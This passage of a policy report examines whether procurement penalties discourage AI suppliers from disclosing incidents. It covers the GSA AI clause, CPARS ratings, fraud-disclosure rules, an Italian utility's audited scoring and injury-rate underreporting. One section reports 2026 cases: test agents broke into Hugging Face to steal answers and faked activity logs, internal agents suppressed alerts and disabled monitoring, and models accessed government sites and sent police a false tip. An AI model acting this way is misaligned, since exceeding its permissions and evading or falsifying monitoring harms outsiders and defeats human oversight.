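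Such a large penalty should push suppliers to report violations they know about. But a notice of a material violation is also a written admission, and a supplier's lawyers may worry that it will be used as evidence in the same kind of case. They could then advise the supplier to treat doubtful violations as immaterial, which the final wording makes easier.

### What suppliers asked for and what they got

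Suppliers objected to more than the reporting duties. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, found that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major concerns about the June draft, including its possible exclusion of open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles", which required LLMs to be truthful and politically neutral. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed several changes from the March draft but asked for a clearer scope and a phased start.

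The Coalition had a good argument against requiring suppliers to report "any known non-adherence". Read literally, the clause would have required a notice for every late form or missing document. Contracting officers would have received many useless notices and might have missed the serious ones. The Coalition asked GSA to drop the duty or limit it to breaches that put government data at risk. GSA limited it to material violations, which gave suppliers much of what they wanted.

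The drawback is that the supplier is the first to judge which violations are material. Companies used a similar loophole in the state data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. GSA could reduce the risk by listing violations that always count as material, such as turning off a safeguard without telling the agency.

The Coalition also asked for a safe harbor for suppliers that break the clause because the company behind the underlying model refuses to change its terms, share information or otherwise cooperate. It did not ask for one that protects suppliers for reporting incidents. The Coalition estimated that most contractors use or integrate LLMs made by others, and argued that they can't force a model developer to give them information or accept the government's terms. GSA partly accommodated this concern by asking suppliers to use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, but kept the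 main supplier responsible for the whole clause.

The Coalition's complaint about the seven-day notice was weaker. It argued that suppliers should not be liable for failing to report model changes they had no practical way to discover. But the June draft counted the seven days from when the supplier identified the change, so a supplier that had not noticed a change was not yet late. The complaint applies better to the draft's separate requirement to give 30 days' advance notice of planned material changes, including changes to the underlying model. A supplier can't give that notice if the model's developer never tells it about the planned change.

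Some requests dealt with the penalties. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft added written notice and a period to fix problems before termination for cause. The draft did not set the length of this period, and the Coalition suggested 30 or 60 days. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, also asked GSA to define the period and to disclose the benchmarks it would use to judge neutrality. A guaranteed repair period would make early reporting less risky, because the supplier would know it had time to act before it could lose the contract.

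The June draft also left the cap on decommissioning costs blank for each contracting officer to fill in. The Coalition pointed out that bidders could not price that risk in advance, and GSA later fixed the cap at 25%. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts on the unbiased AI principles. The final clause comes close, requiring "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective.

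*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms a significant improvement but still saw some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause leaves vague. Both were concerned about politics rather than incident reports, but a supplier that has just reported a fault would have a similar worry. If officials have wide discretion and vague standards, the supplier can't be sure they will judge it on how it handled the fault.

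### No points deducted, but no promise either

The March draft set no incident score and deducted no points for a report, and none of the later changes Will describes added such a score. Under the GSA clause, a report can therefore hurt a supplier mainly through officials' discretion to suspend the system, end the contract, write a poor rating or mark down the next bid. The Australian government's questions for AI suppliers also leave the judgment to the buyer. Cision's pass-or-fail criterion on past security incidents comes closer to a formal penalty.

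GSA could have promised suppliers that officials would not count a prompt report against them, or would count it in their favor. Some officers will surely value candor anyway, since the government needs to know when a system may be stopping payments by mistake. The clause has been in force for less than two months, too short a time to show how officers treat suppliers that report.

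## What followed when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, disclosed AI incidents between July and October 2026, and governments, police and prosecutors reacted publicly to several of them. Most of these incidents happened during the companies' internal testing and research, and they affected outsiders rather than customers. They are therefore better evidence of how disclosure harms a company in general than of how it harms a company's chances in a tender.

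### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI agents that were taking an internal hacking test reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, then published a technical report and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate.

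OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face already had evidence of the break-in by then, so hiding it would have been very risky for OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that nobody else had noticed.

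The outside investigation could not determine whether OpenAI should have disclosed the problem sooner. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May but limited the researchers to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus restitution for people and organizations that lost money (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would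 total only $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it calls risky, which could cost the company far more (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

### The Medicare portal incident

OpenAI then searched its older records and found an incident that the victim had missed. An agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but the government said it had not reached any personal information. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026),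 which is based on those documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent gains access |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has heard by this date |
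| September 22 | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces the incident |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the incident and then another four to report it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the incident when they met earlier in September.

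The agency was also slow, taking 12 days to ask for details after OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Some of that delay was OpenAI's fault, because it had written to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Calling the agency's head of security would probably have saved at least the first day and a half.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" about the breach and complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He announced an inquiry that would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach themselves.

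That second question matters for suppliers' incentives. The Australian government had not noticed the incident in the 12 weeks before OpenAI's email, so OpenAI might have got away with saying nothing. The Medicare notice is therefore better evidence of candor than the Hugging Face announcement. It isn't conclusive, because investigators in California were already looking into OpenAI by then and could have found the incident in its records.

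### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic made its first disclosure on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched far more of its records, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four models involved had been in tests built by the same partner and that Anthropic notified everyone affected.

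On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a second group of incidents, several of which affected government websites. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. None went any further, and Anthropic itself reported them to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

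In another incident, a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder on July 18. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic detected the incident in late September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

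Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior, which probably slowed some of its research. A buyer might reasonably count such a step in a supplier's favor, because it reduces the risk of another incident while the supplier works on a fix.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers across the industry to report incidents at once and repair any damage quickly. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government.

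### Penalties for incidents and penalties for delay

| Incident | Who found it | When the affected party heard from the company | Main public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | It already knew | Unsafe testing, misleading the public |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | About 12 weeks after the event | The breach and the late notice |
| False murder tip | Anthropic | About 11 weeks after the event | Slow detection and late notice |

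Punishing a supplier for an incident gives it more reason to stay silent, while punishing it only for reporting late gives it a reason to report quickly once it finds one. Albanese's rebuke criticized both the incident and the delay, so another company could respond by reporting sooner or by not reporting at all.

The effect of a penalty for delay also depends on whether the delay is counted from the incident or from its discovery. OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident at least 29 days before it told the agency. Anthropic told the police within about two weeks of finding the false tip. Anthropic was much faster counted from discovery, but the two companies were about equally slow counted from the incident.

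Affected people care most about the total time, since a fault can keep doing damage until someone finds it. But a penalty based on total time is harshest for companies that search their old records, because any incident they find there is already late. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that reporting an incident costs a supplier $500,000 and getting caught concealing it costs $3 million. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, concealment costs $600,000 on average, so the supplier reports. If the incident is three months old and the buyer adds $200,000 for lateness, reporting costs $700,000 and concealment is cheaper.

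Starting the clock at discovery avoids that problem but gives a supplier no reason to look for incidents. It also works less well once a supplier has missed the deadline, because a firm that has kept an incident to itself for a month faces the same $700,000 and may decide never to disclose it. Such a firm would have more reason to come forward if the penalty grew gradually with each day instead of applying in full on the first late day.

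A strict deadline can also produce reports with too little detail. OpenAI waited because it wanted to give Australia a complete account. In Europe, it reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most powerful AI models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Companies can report both quickly and fully if they send a short notice first and the details later, but officials then have to accept that the first notice will contain gaps and mistakes.

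News coverage concentrated on these reactions, which came from politicians, police and regulators, so it is a poor guide to whether any customer paused, reviewed or dropped a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. A buyer that gives OpenAI a slightly lower score next year because of the Medicare incident may not tell anyone, including OpenAI.

### What the companies had to report

OpenAI had no clear legal duty in the United States to report the Hugging Face incident. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold".

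The reporting threshold is high. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the law's "catastrophic risks" are those that could injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState (2025). Mission Local reports that dangerously deceptive behavior by a model can also count, but only outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but they did so during a test, which may be why state officials didn't treat the incident as reportable.

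A high threshold could help the Office of Emergency Services notice serious incidents, which it might miss among thousands of minor reports. The office told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But SB 53 is also supposed to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). A threshold that excludes the best-known AI incident of the year leaves out much of that evidence. After the incident, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

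New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, will shorten the reporting deadline for developers to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta note that both laws use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, and that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met it. So a 72-hour deadline probably would not have sped up the Medicare notice.

The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from public-records requests, so a supplier's rivals and customers can't obtain them that way. This makes reporting less damaging for the supplier, but a city choosing between two suppliers can't use the reports to learn which one is more dangerous. The same law protects employees at these companies who raise concerns about serious risks, which makes it riskier to conceal incidents.

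EU law is broader but less clear. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta point out that the Hugging Face incident arguably involved none of these. The European Commission has said cybersecurity breaches can count, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI may therefore have reported without having to, and then faced an investigation into its report. The AI Office might well have investigated anyway, since the incident was already public.

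Developers that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

Article 73 of the AI Act matters more for ordinary suppliers. It covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. As adopted in 2024, it requires suppliers to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it, and within 10 days if someone may have died as a result. If supplier A from the invented city tender sold its system in Europe, it would have to decide whether a wrongly stopped payment violated a family's fundamental rights. The twelve mistakes that a clerk caught would probably not count as serious incidents, because they did no harm.

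The White House's demand for immediate disclosure has less legal force than any of these laws, although it sounds stricter. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some narrower duties exist, such as the requirement that public companies disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Anthropic filed to go public in October, so this duty would apply to it once its shares are listed.

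Three federal agencies have also published voluntary guidance, which Hoefer describes. The guidance uses "control incident" for cases where an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and so undermines the limits its operator set, whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company. It defines near misses separately and sets up channels for reporting them.

The definition of an incident could determine what a buyer learns. If a city's tender asked only for critical safety incidents as California defines them, OpenAI could probably leave out the Hugging Face break-in and still answer truthfully. Under the federal definition, OpenAI would almost certainly have to list it, along with many incidents that never affected anyone else. The Medicare and visa-form incidents would probably count as well.

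### How many incidents stayed private

In September OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models acted without authorization or evaded oversight. By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The public therefore heard about most of them months after they happened.

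According to California's complaint, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than four times the number of published cases. The two figures may not be comparable, since one published case could cover several losses of control, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the office and that its effort to understand and address the problem has been "extensive and transparent".

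Outsiders have also found incidents that companies had not announced. Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, Mission Local reports. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The list of published incidents is therefore probably incomplete, but nobody outside the companies can say what share of all incidents they represent.

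OpenAI and Anthropic kept disclosing incidents after the penalties began. OpenAI published more cases after the Australian rebuke, and Anthropic released its October report about two weeks after the rebuke. This is some evidence that penalties don't always silence companies. But journalists, outside researchers and several governments were looking for incidents at both companies, so their chance of getting caught hiding one was probably much higher than that of a small firm selling benefits software to a city. A penalty that OpenAI can absorb might also be enough to make such a firm hide an incident.

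OpenAI's disclosures have since become evidence against it. Boone reports that Bonta pointed to an account OpenAI published in October of internal agents that had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Hoefer had warned two weeks before the lawsuit that disclosures could be used this way. A candid report of what failed and when engineers knew helps other developers prevent the next incident, but it also helps a prosecutor build a case.

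Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and misleading the public about it, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for that by publishing a report. Even so, a lawyer at another AI company who reads the complaint may advise engineers to write less down. The lawsuit is less than three weeks old, so any such effect wouldn't show up yet in the number of published incidents.

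## Past-performance ratings of US federal contractors

An AI company that reports an incident to one federal agency may suffer for it years later, when another agency reads the first one's rating of its work in CPARS, the government's database of past-performance ratings. An official at the buying agency writes each rating and may leave things out, so the record can mislead later buyers even if the supplier disclosed everything.

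### How an official writes a rating

According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the contracting officer, or someone the officer names, drafts an evaluation partway through the contract, at its end, or both. The drafter grades the supplier on several factors, usually including quality, schedule, cost control and management, and explains the grades in writing. The five grades are unsatisfactory, marginal, satisfactory, very good and exceptional.

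None of the usual factors covers AI incidents, so an incident would probably affect the grade for quality or management. Suppose a supplier finds that its benefits agent has been skipping a check and tells the agency within two days. With five grades to choose from, the official could mark quality as marginal because of the skipped check and management as very good because of the prompt disclosure. The official could also give no credit for the disclosure.

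The supplier then has 14 days to comment before officials at other agencies can see the evaluation. When the government proposed this deadline, the law firm Taft's *What Have You Done For Me Lately* (2013) objected that it cut suppliers' time to respond by more than half and did nothing to make agencies file evaluations promptly. Suppliers may still comment later, according to the statutory notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, but other agencies may already have read the evaluation. Finding the cause of an AI failure can easily take more than two weeks, so a supplier may have to respond before it knows what went wrong.

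If the supplier disagrees with the evaluation, an official one level above the drafter makes the final decision. The supplier can then file a legal claim, but this may take months or years, and the boards that hear appeals can't order a particular grade. PilieroMazza argues that the reviewer is too close to the drafter to be neutral, and that agencies should hide disputed ratings until the disputes are resolved. The firm has an interest in this argument because it represents contractors in these disputes. But even if unfair grades are rare, fear of one can affect whether a supplier reports an incident, because the supplier has to decide before it knows who will judge it.

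### How long a bad grade can cost a supplier

Agencies must generally consider past performance when they negotiate purchases above a set dollar value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*. Federal purchasing rules direct them to use a rating for three years after the contract ends, or six years for construction. But the law firm PilieroMazza warns suppliers that a rating has no fixed expiry date, and cites a recent dispute at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

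The VA asked for bids on support services and received 43. Centre Law Group's *GAO Reminds Agencies that “Less Favorable” Doesn’t Mean “Ignored”* explains that price and past performance counted about equally. The department ignored ratings on contracts more than three years old, although it had told bidders only that recent experience "may be viewed more favorably". A losing bidder protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on such protests. In June 2026 GAO decided that the VA could give older work less weight but could not ignore it.

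A single grade can therefore hurt a supplier in several competitions. In the earlier example, reporting an incident cost $500,000 because it cut the chance of winning one $5 million contract by ten percentage points. If the resulting grade cuts the chance by as much in four such competitions, the report costs $2 million. With a $3 million penalty for concealment, the supplier would then report only if the chance of discovery exceeded two in three, rather than one in six. A buyer could offset this by making the penalty for concealment last as long as the grade does.

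### What officials leave out

Terminations are the easiest part of a supplier's record to check, because agencies also log them elsewhere. GAO's *Federal Contractors* (2024) compared those logs with the federal database officials use to check whether a bidder is fit to hold a contract. Officials had entered 2,384 records into the database through CPARS for fiscal years 2019 through 2023, and 90% of them concerned terminations. Another 335 terminations were missing. On these figures, officials failed to record roughly one termination in seven, although the rules gave them three days to do so.

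They also left out 52 administrative agreements, in which a firm facing a ban from federal contracts promises to make specific changes. GSA blamed gaps in its guidance and staff who didn't know about the requirement. The Defense Department had little idea why 166 of its records were missing. GAO had already stressed the need for complete data on contractors in reports from 2009, 2013 and 2021.

The suppliers had not concealed these terminations, since the agencies had ended the contracts. If officials overlook an event that clear, they probably overlook many smaller ones, such as an AI incident that the supplier reported and fixed within a week.

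Inflated grades are harder to document than missing records, because checking a grade means judging the work again. But officials have reasons to grade generously. A marginal grade can lead to a rebuttal, a review by a superior and a legal claim, while a satisfactory one usually leads to none of these. An official who chose the supplier may also be reluctant to record that the choice was poor. PilieroMazza suggests that some agencies, by contrast, use bad ratings as leverage in negotiations.

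Generous grading may encourage suppliers to report incidents. If officials rarely write down an incident that a supplier discloses, disclosing it does little harm to the supplier's chances in later competitions. But the next agency buys the system without hearing about the fault. A cautious supplier also can't be sure that its own official will be generous.

### The plan to record only failures

In 2025 Congress considered replacing the Defense Department's five grades with a record of failures alone. Representative Elise Stefanik proposed the change as an amendment to the House defense bill (Edwards, 2025, *Congress Eyes ‘Negative-Only’ Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance*). The House passed its bill on September 10 by 231 votes to 196, and the Senate passed one with a similar plan on October 9 by 77 to 20 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*). SmallGovCon expected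 the plan to survive because the two versions were similar, but Congress left the plan out of the final act, which President Trump signed on December 18.

The House text, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, would have required officials to report "negative performance events" within 30 days of verifying them. These events included late deliveries, defective products, breaches of safety rules, and significant cybersecurity breaches caused by a contractor's negligence. Officials could have mentioned good or neutral performance only to put a failure in context. They would not have had to write regular evaluations of suppliers without a verified failure. CPARS would have calculated a score automatically, adjusting for the dollar value of a supplier's contracts and its number of transactions.

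Supporters wanted to make ratings less subjective, save officials' time, and help new firms, which have no record of good ratings. Under the bill, officials could not have treated the absence of negative events as a weakness. Suppliers could have seen their scores and the data behind them, and filed rebuttals for later evaluators to read. Adjusting for the amount of work would also have improved on the city's rule of one point per incident.

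However, the adjustment might have worked badly for AI. Suppose two suppliers each have a $1 million contract. One charges 50 cents per claim and handles two million claims, and the other charges $10 and handles 100,000. If both have five incidents, they would get the same score based on dollar value, although the second has 20 times as many incidents per claim. Counting transactions could fix this if each claim counted as a transaction, but the bill did not define the term.

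The plan also gave officials little way to reward candor. The bill let them use correspondence to verify an event, so a supplier's own notice could have become the evidence against it. An official could have mentioned the prompt notice as context, but the formula did not count it. The plan could therefore have made an honest notice more harmful to defense contractors, who must already report certain cyber incidents.

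Officials would also have had a reason not to report events. The 30 days ran from the date an official verified an event, so a busy official could avoid the paperwork by not investigating. The supplier's record would then have looked as clean as that of a supplier whose work was faultless. Under the five-grade system, a missing evaluation at least leaves a visible gap in the record.

PilieroMazza complained instead that the plan would not have helped a supplier whose record was wrong. SmallGovCon pointed out that civilian agencies would have kept the five grades, so evaluators would have had to compare two kinds of record. The regulations could have fixed some of these problems, and the bill called for GAO to review the accuracy and fairness of the scores within three years.

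The plan does not appear in the section list of the House committee chairman's draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. That isn't strong evidence that Congress has abandoned it, because the original proposal entered the House bill as an amendment.

The 2026 act did make a smaller change to past performance. It required the Defense Department to issue guidance within a year on accepting records of commercial work, checking references from private customers, and using demonstrations and tests where few firms have relevant experience. PilieroMazza says the aim is to bring in more small and new suppliers. Tests could also help with the reporting problem, because a supplier can't improve its result by withholding an incident. References would help less if suppliers choose which customers to name.

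### The duty to disclose fraud

Contractors already face severe penalties under federal purchasing rules for failing to report some kinds of misconduct. Since December 2008, FAR 52.203-13 has required them to notify the agency's inspector general in writing when they have credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation or certain crimes, including fraud, bribery and conflicts of interest, in connection with a contract. The clause applies to larger contracts, originally those worth more than $5 million and lasting at least 120 days.

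A related rule covers contractors of every size. If an owner, director or senior manager knowingly fails to disclose such evidence or a significant overpayment in time, the government can suspend the firm or ban it from new contracts. The duty to disclose lasts until three years after the final payment.

Most AI incidents would not trigger the disclosure requirement. An AI agent that stops a benefits payment by mistake does not make the supplier guilty of fraud. But if the supplier bills the agency for human checks and learns that nobody performed them, it may have to disclose that, especially if it has kept billing.

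The False Claims Act offers a modest discount for disclosure. A court can reduce the usual triple damages to as little as double if the firm reports what it knows within 30 days of learning it and before any legal action begins, and cooperates fully. On a $1 million loss, this can lower damages from $3 million to $2 million. But at a 25% chance of discovery, staying silent costs only $750,000 on average. A firm that cared only about these damages would disclose only if the chance of discovery were above two in three.

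The threat of a ban can make disclosure cheaper than silence. If a ban would cost the firm another $10 million in profit and the chance of discovery is 25%, silence costs $3.25 million on average, more than disclosure would. The firm might still be banned for the original fraud if it discloses, but officials are supposed to count prompt disclosure in its favor when they decide.

The 2008 clause also addresses firms that avoid looking for their own misconduct. It requires contractors to review their practices periodically and give employees a way to report misconduct, which resembles the duty to monitor that Arlen and Kraakman recommend. However, this requirement exempts small businesses and contracts for commercial products and services, which include many AI systems. Suppliers of those systems must disclose fraud they know about, but this clause doesn't require them to set up a program to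 find it.

Nobody appears to publish a government-wide total of these disclosures. Some inspectors general, including those of the Defense Department and GSA, have reported how many they receive. These counts can show whether firms use the system, but not what share of violations they disclose, because nobody knows how many violations occur.

### A utility that scored contractors on audits

The strongest evidence that scoring can improve contractors' work comes from Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water in the Rome area. Acea based its contractors' scores on its own inspectors' findings. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) covers 8,974 inspections of 73 contractors between 2007 and 2017.

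In October 2007, after several fatal accidents, Acea began inspecting maintenance work on its power network against a fixed list of 136 items, ranging from helmets and warning signs to machinery and workers' legal status. Each week Acea chose the sites at random. It also drew the three-person inspection teams at random from about 12 engineers, to reduce the risk of bribery and bias. Inspectors marked each item as pass, fail or impossible to inspect, and could usually check about 34 items per visit.

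Acea did not explain the purpose at first. In December 2007 it told contractors that it planned to use the results in awarding contracts, under this formula:

score = 0.75 × price discount + 0.25 × reputation index

The discount is the percentage that a bidder takes off Acea's maximum price. The reputation index is the share of items that a contractor passed in the previous 12 months, weighted by importance. Passing another 10% of the items raised a bidder's score as much as increasing its discount by 3.3 percentage points. For example, a contractor with an index of 90% and a discount of 25% would score 0.4125, beating one with an index of 60% and a discount of 34%, which would score 0.405. A firm with fewer than seven inspections received the average index of the bidders in that auction, so a new firm neither gained nor lost much from having no record.

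Contractors passed about 25% of the checks before the announcement and more than 80% by the time Acea held its first scored auction. The rate later settled at around 90%. Three of the categories that inspectors checked most often show the pattern:

| Share of checks passed | Before the announcement | After it, before scoring | During scored auctions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
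| Order at the work site | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Safety at the work site | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |

The link to future contracts seems to have improved safety habits beyond any effect of having inspectors around. Inspections had already begun when the pass rate was about 25%, and the rate jumped after Acea announced the link. Items that counted for more in the index also went from the most likely to fail to the most likely to pass, which suggests that contractors were responding to the formula.

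The contractors also seem to have done better work, not just learned to pass inspections. Power cuts became fewer and shorter relative to those at comparable utilities, although neither their number nor their length was part of the index. Acea's water business, which did not adopt the system, showed no similar improvement in leaks.

Acea apparently paid little for this. Contractors offered larger discounts at first, probably because they needed to win jobs to earn a reputation score, then returned to roughly their earlier prices. Andreyanov and colleagues valued the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million a year. Even under their most pessimistic assumption about prices, the extra cost was about €2.2 million.

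Their estimate of the safety benefit, €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, is much less certain. It relies on an old rule of thumb that one worker dies for every 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses, which implies that the reform prevented between 0.54 and 0.82 deaths a year. A search of local newspapers found four deaths on Acea's contracts in 15 years. Some of those years came after the reform, and the newspapers may have missed deaths, but the estimate still looks high.

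The study is also a limited test of scoring. Acea used the formula for only about a year, in 35 auctions, and dropped it in 2011 after complaints from contractors and a dispute over whether procurement law allowed buyers to score a bidder's history. It went back to choosing on price but kept inspecting, and inspectors could now suspend work if they found major problems. The pass rate still stayed near 90% for years. The prospect of scoring probably started the improvement, but inspections and the threat of suspension may have been enough to maintain it.

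Some of the worst contractors may also have left. Of 70 firms that bid before the announcement, 36 never bid afterwards. They left gradually, and their earlier bids looked similar to those of the firms that stayed, so their exit probably explains only a small part of the result.

### Why audited scores don't punish honesty

Acea's inspectors recorded missing helmets themselves, so a contractor could not raise its index by keeping quiet about one. Its best option was to supply the helmet. If Acea had asked contractors to list their own violations, as buyers do when they rely on injury records that contractors keep, a firm could have earned the same points by leaving some out. The study shows that scoring can improve compliance when someone other than the contractor measures it. It doesn't show what happens to contractors' own reports, which played no part in the score.

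Random inspections also allow fair comparisons between firms of different sizes. A large contractor gets more visits than a small one, but the index is the share of checks passed, so extra visits don't lower its score.

Andreyanov and colleagues cite CPARS, the US system, as evidence that a government can monitor contractors on a large scale. Unlike Acea's scores, however, CPARS grades come from the officials who manage each contract, and nobody chooses at random which work they examine. Copying Acea's formula without its inspections would mean scoring suppliers on whatever those officials happened to record.

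An AI buyer would also need to choose carefully what to audit. Supplier A in the city tender reported seven incidents per million claims. If that was its true rate, a random sample of 10,000 claims would contain an average of 0.07 incidents, so an auditor would usually find none. Acea's inspectors had an easier job because they checked everyday precautions, which contractors often neglected. A city could similarly check whether the supplier's logs are complete, whether engineers investigate alerts, and whether staff review the cases the contract requires them to.

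## Injury rates used to screen construction contractors

Acea's inspectors counted violations themselves, but many companies that hire construction contractors rely on the contractors' own injury counts. A client such as a refinery or a power company asks each contractor for its injury rate and may bar it from bidding if the rate is too high. This is the closest existing practice to scoring AI suppliers on disclosed incidents, because the contractor does the counting and can lose work if the count is high.

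### How one injury can shut out a small firm

US construction firms with more than ten employees must log work-related injuries under rules set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. An injury is "recordable" if it makes the worker lose consciousness, miss work or change duties, or if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid. Clients use these logs to compare firms by their total recordable incident rate (TRIR):

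TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of injuries per 100 workers.

Suppose a roofing firm has 20 workers, who together work 40,000 hours a year, and a client rejects any contractor with an injury rate above 3.0. If the firm's only injury that year is a cut hand that needs stitches, its rate is 1 × 200,000 ÷ 40,000, or 5.0, and it can't bid. But if a clinic closes the cut with adhesive strips instead, OSHA's rules treat that as first aid, and the rate is zero. At a firm with 1,000 workers, one recorded injury would raise the rate by only 0.1, so the small firm gains far more from keeping an injury off its log.

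The rate also doesn't reflect severity. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) points out that a cut needing four stitches counts as much as a death, and that a near miss that could have killed someone doesn't count at all.

### How many injuries the logs leave out

Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the OSHA logs of 38 contractors at one large construction site in the northwestern United States with medical claims. The site's owner had arranged insurance for all the contractors, so the claims provided a separate count of injuries. The contractors logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year and left out another 10.90 that they should have logged, or about 78% of the total.

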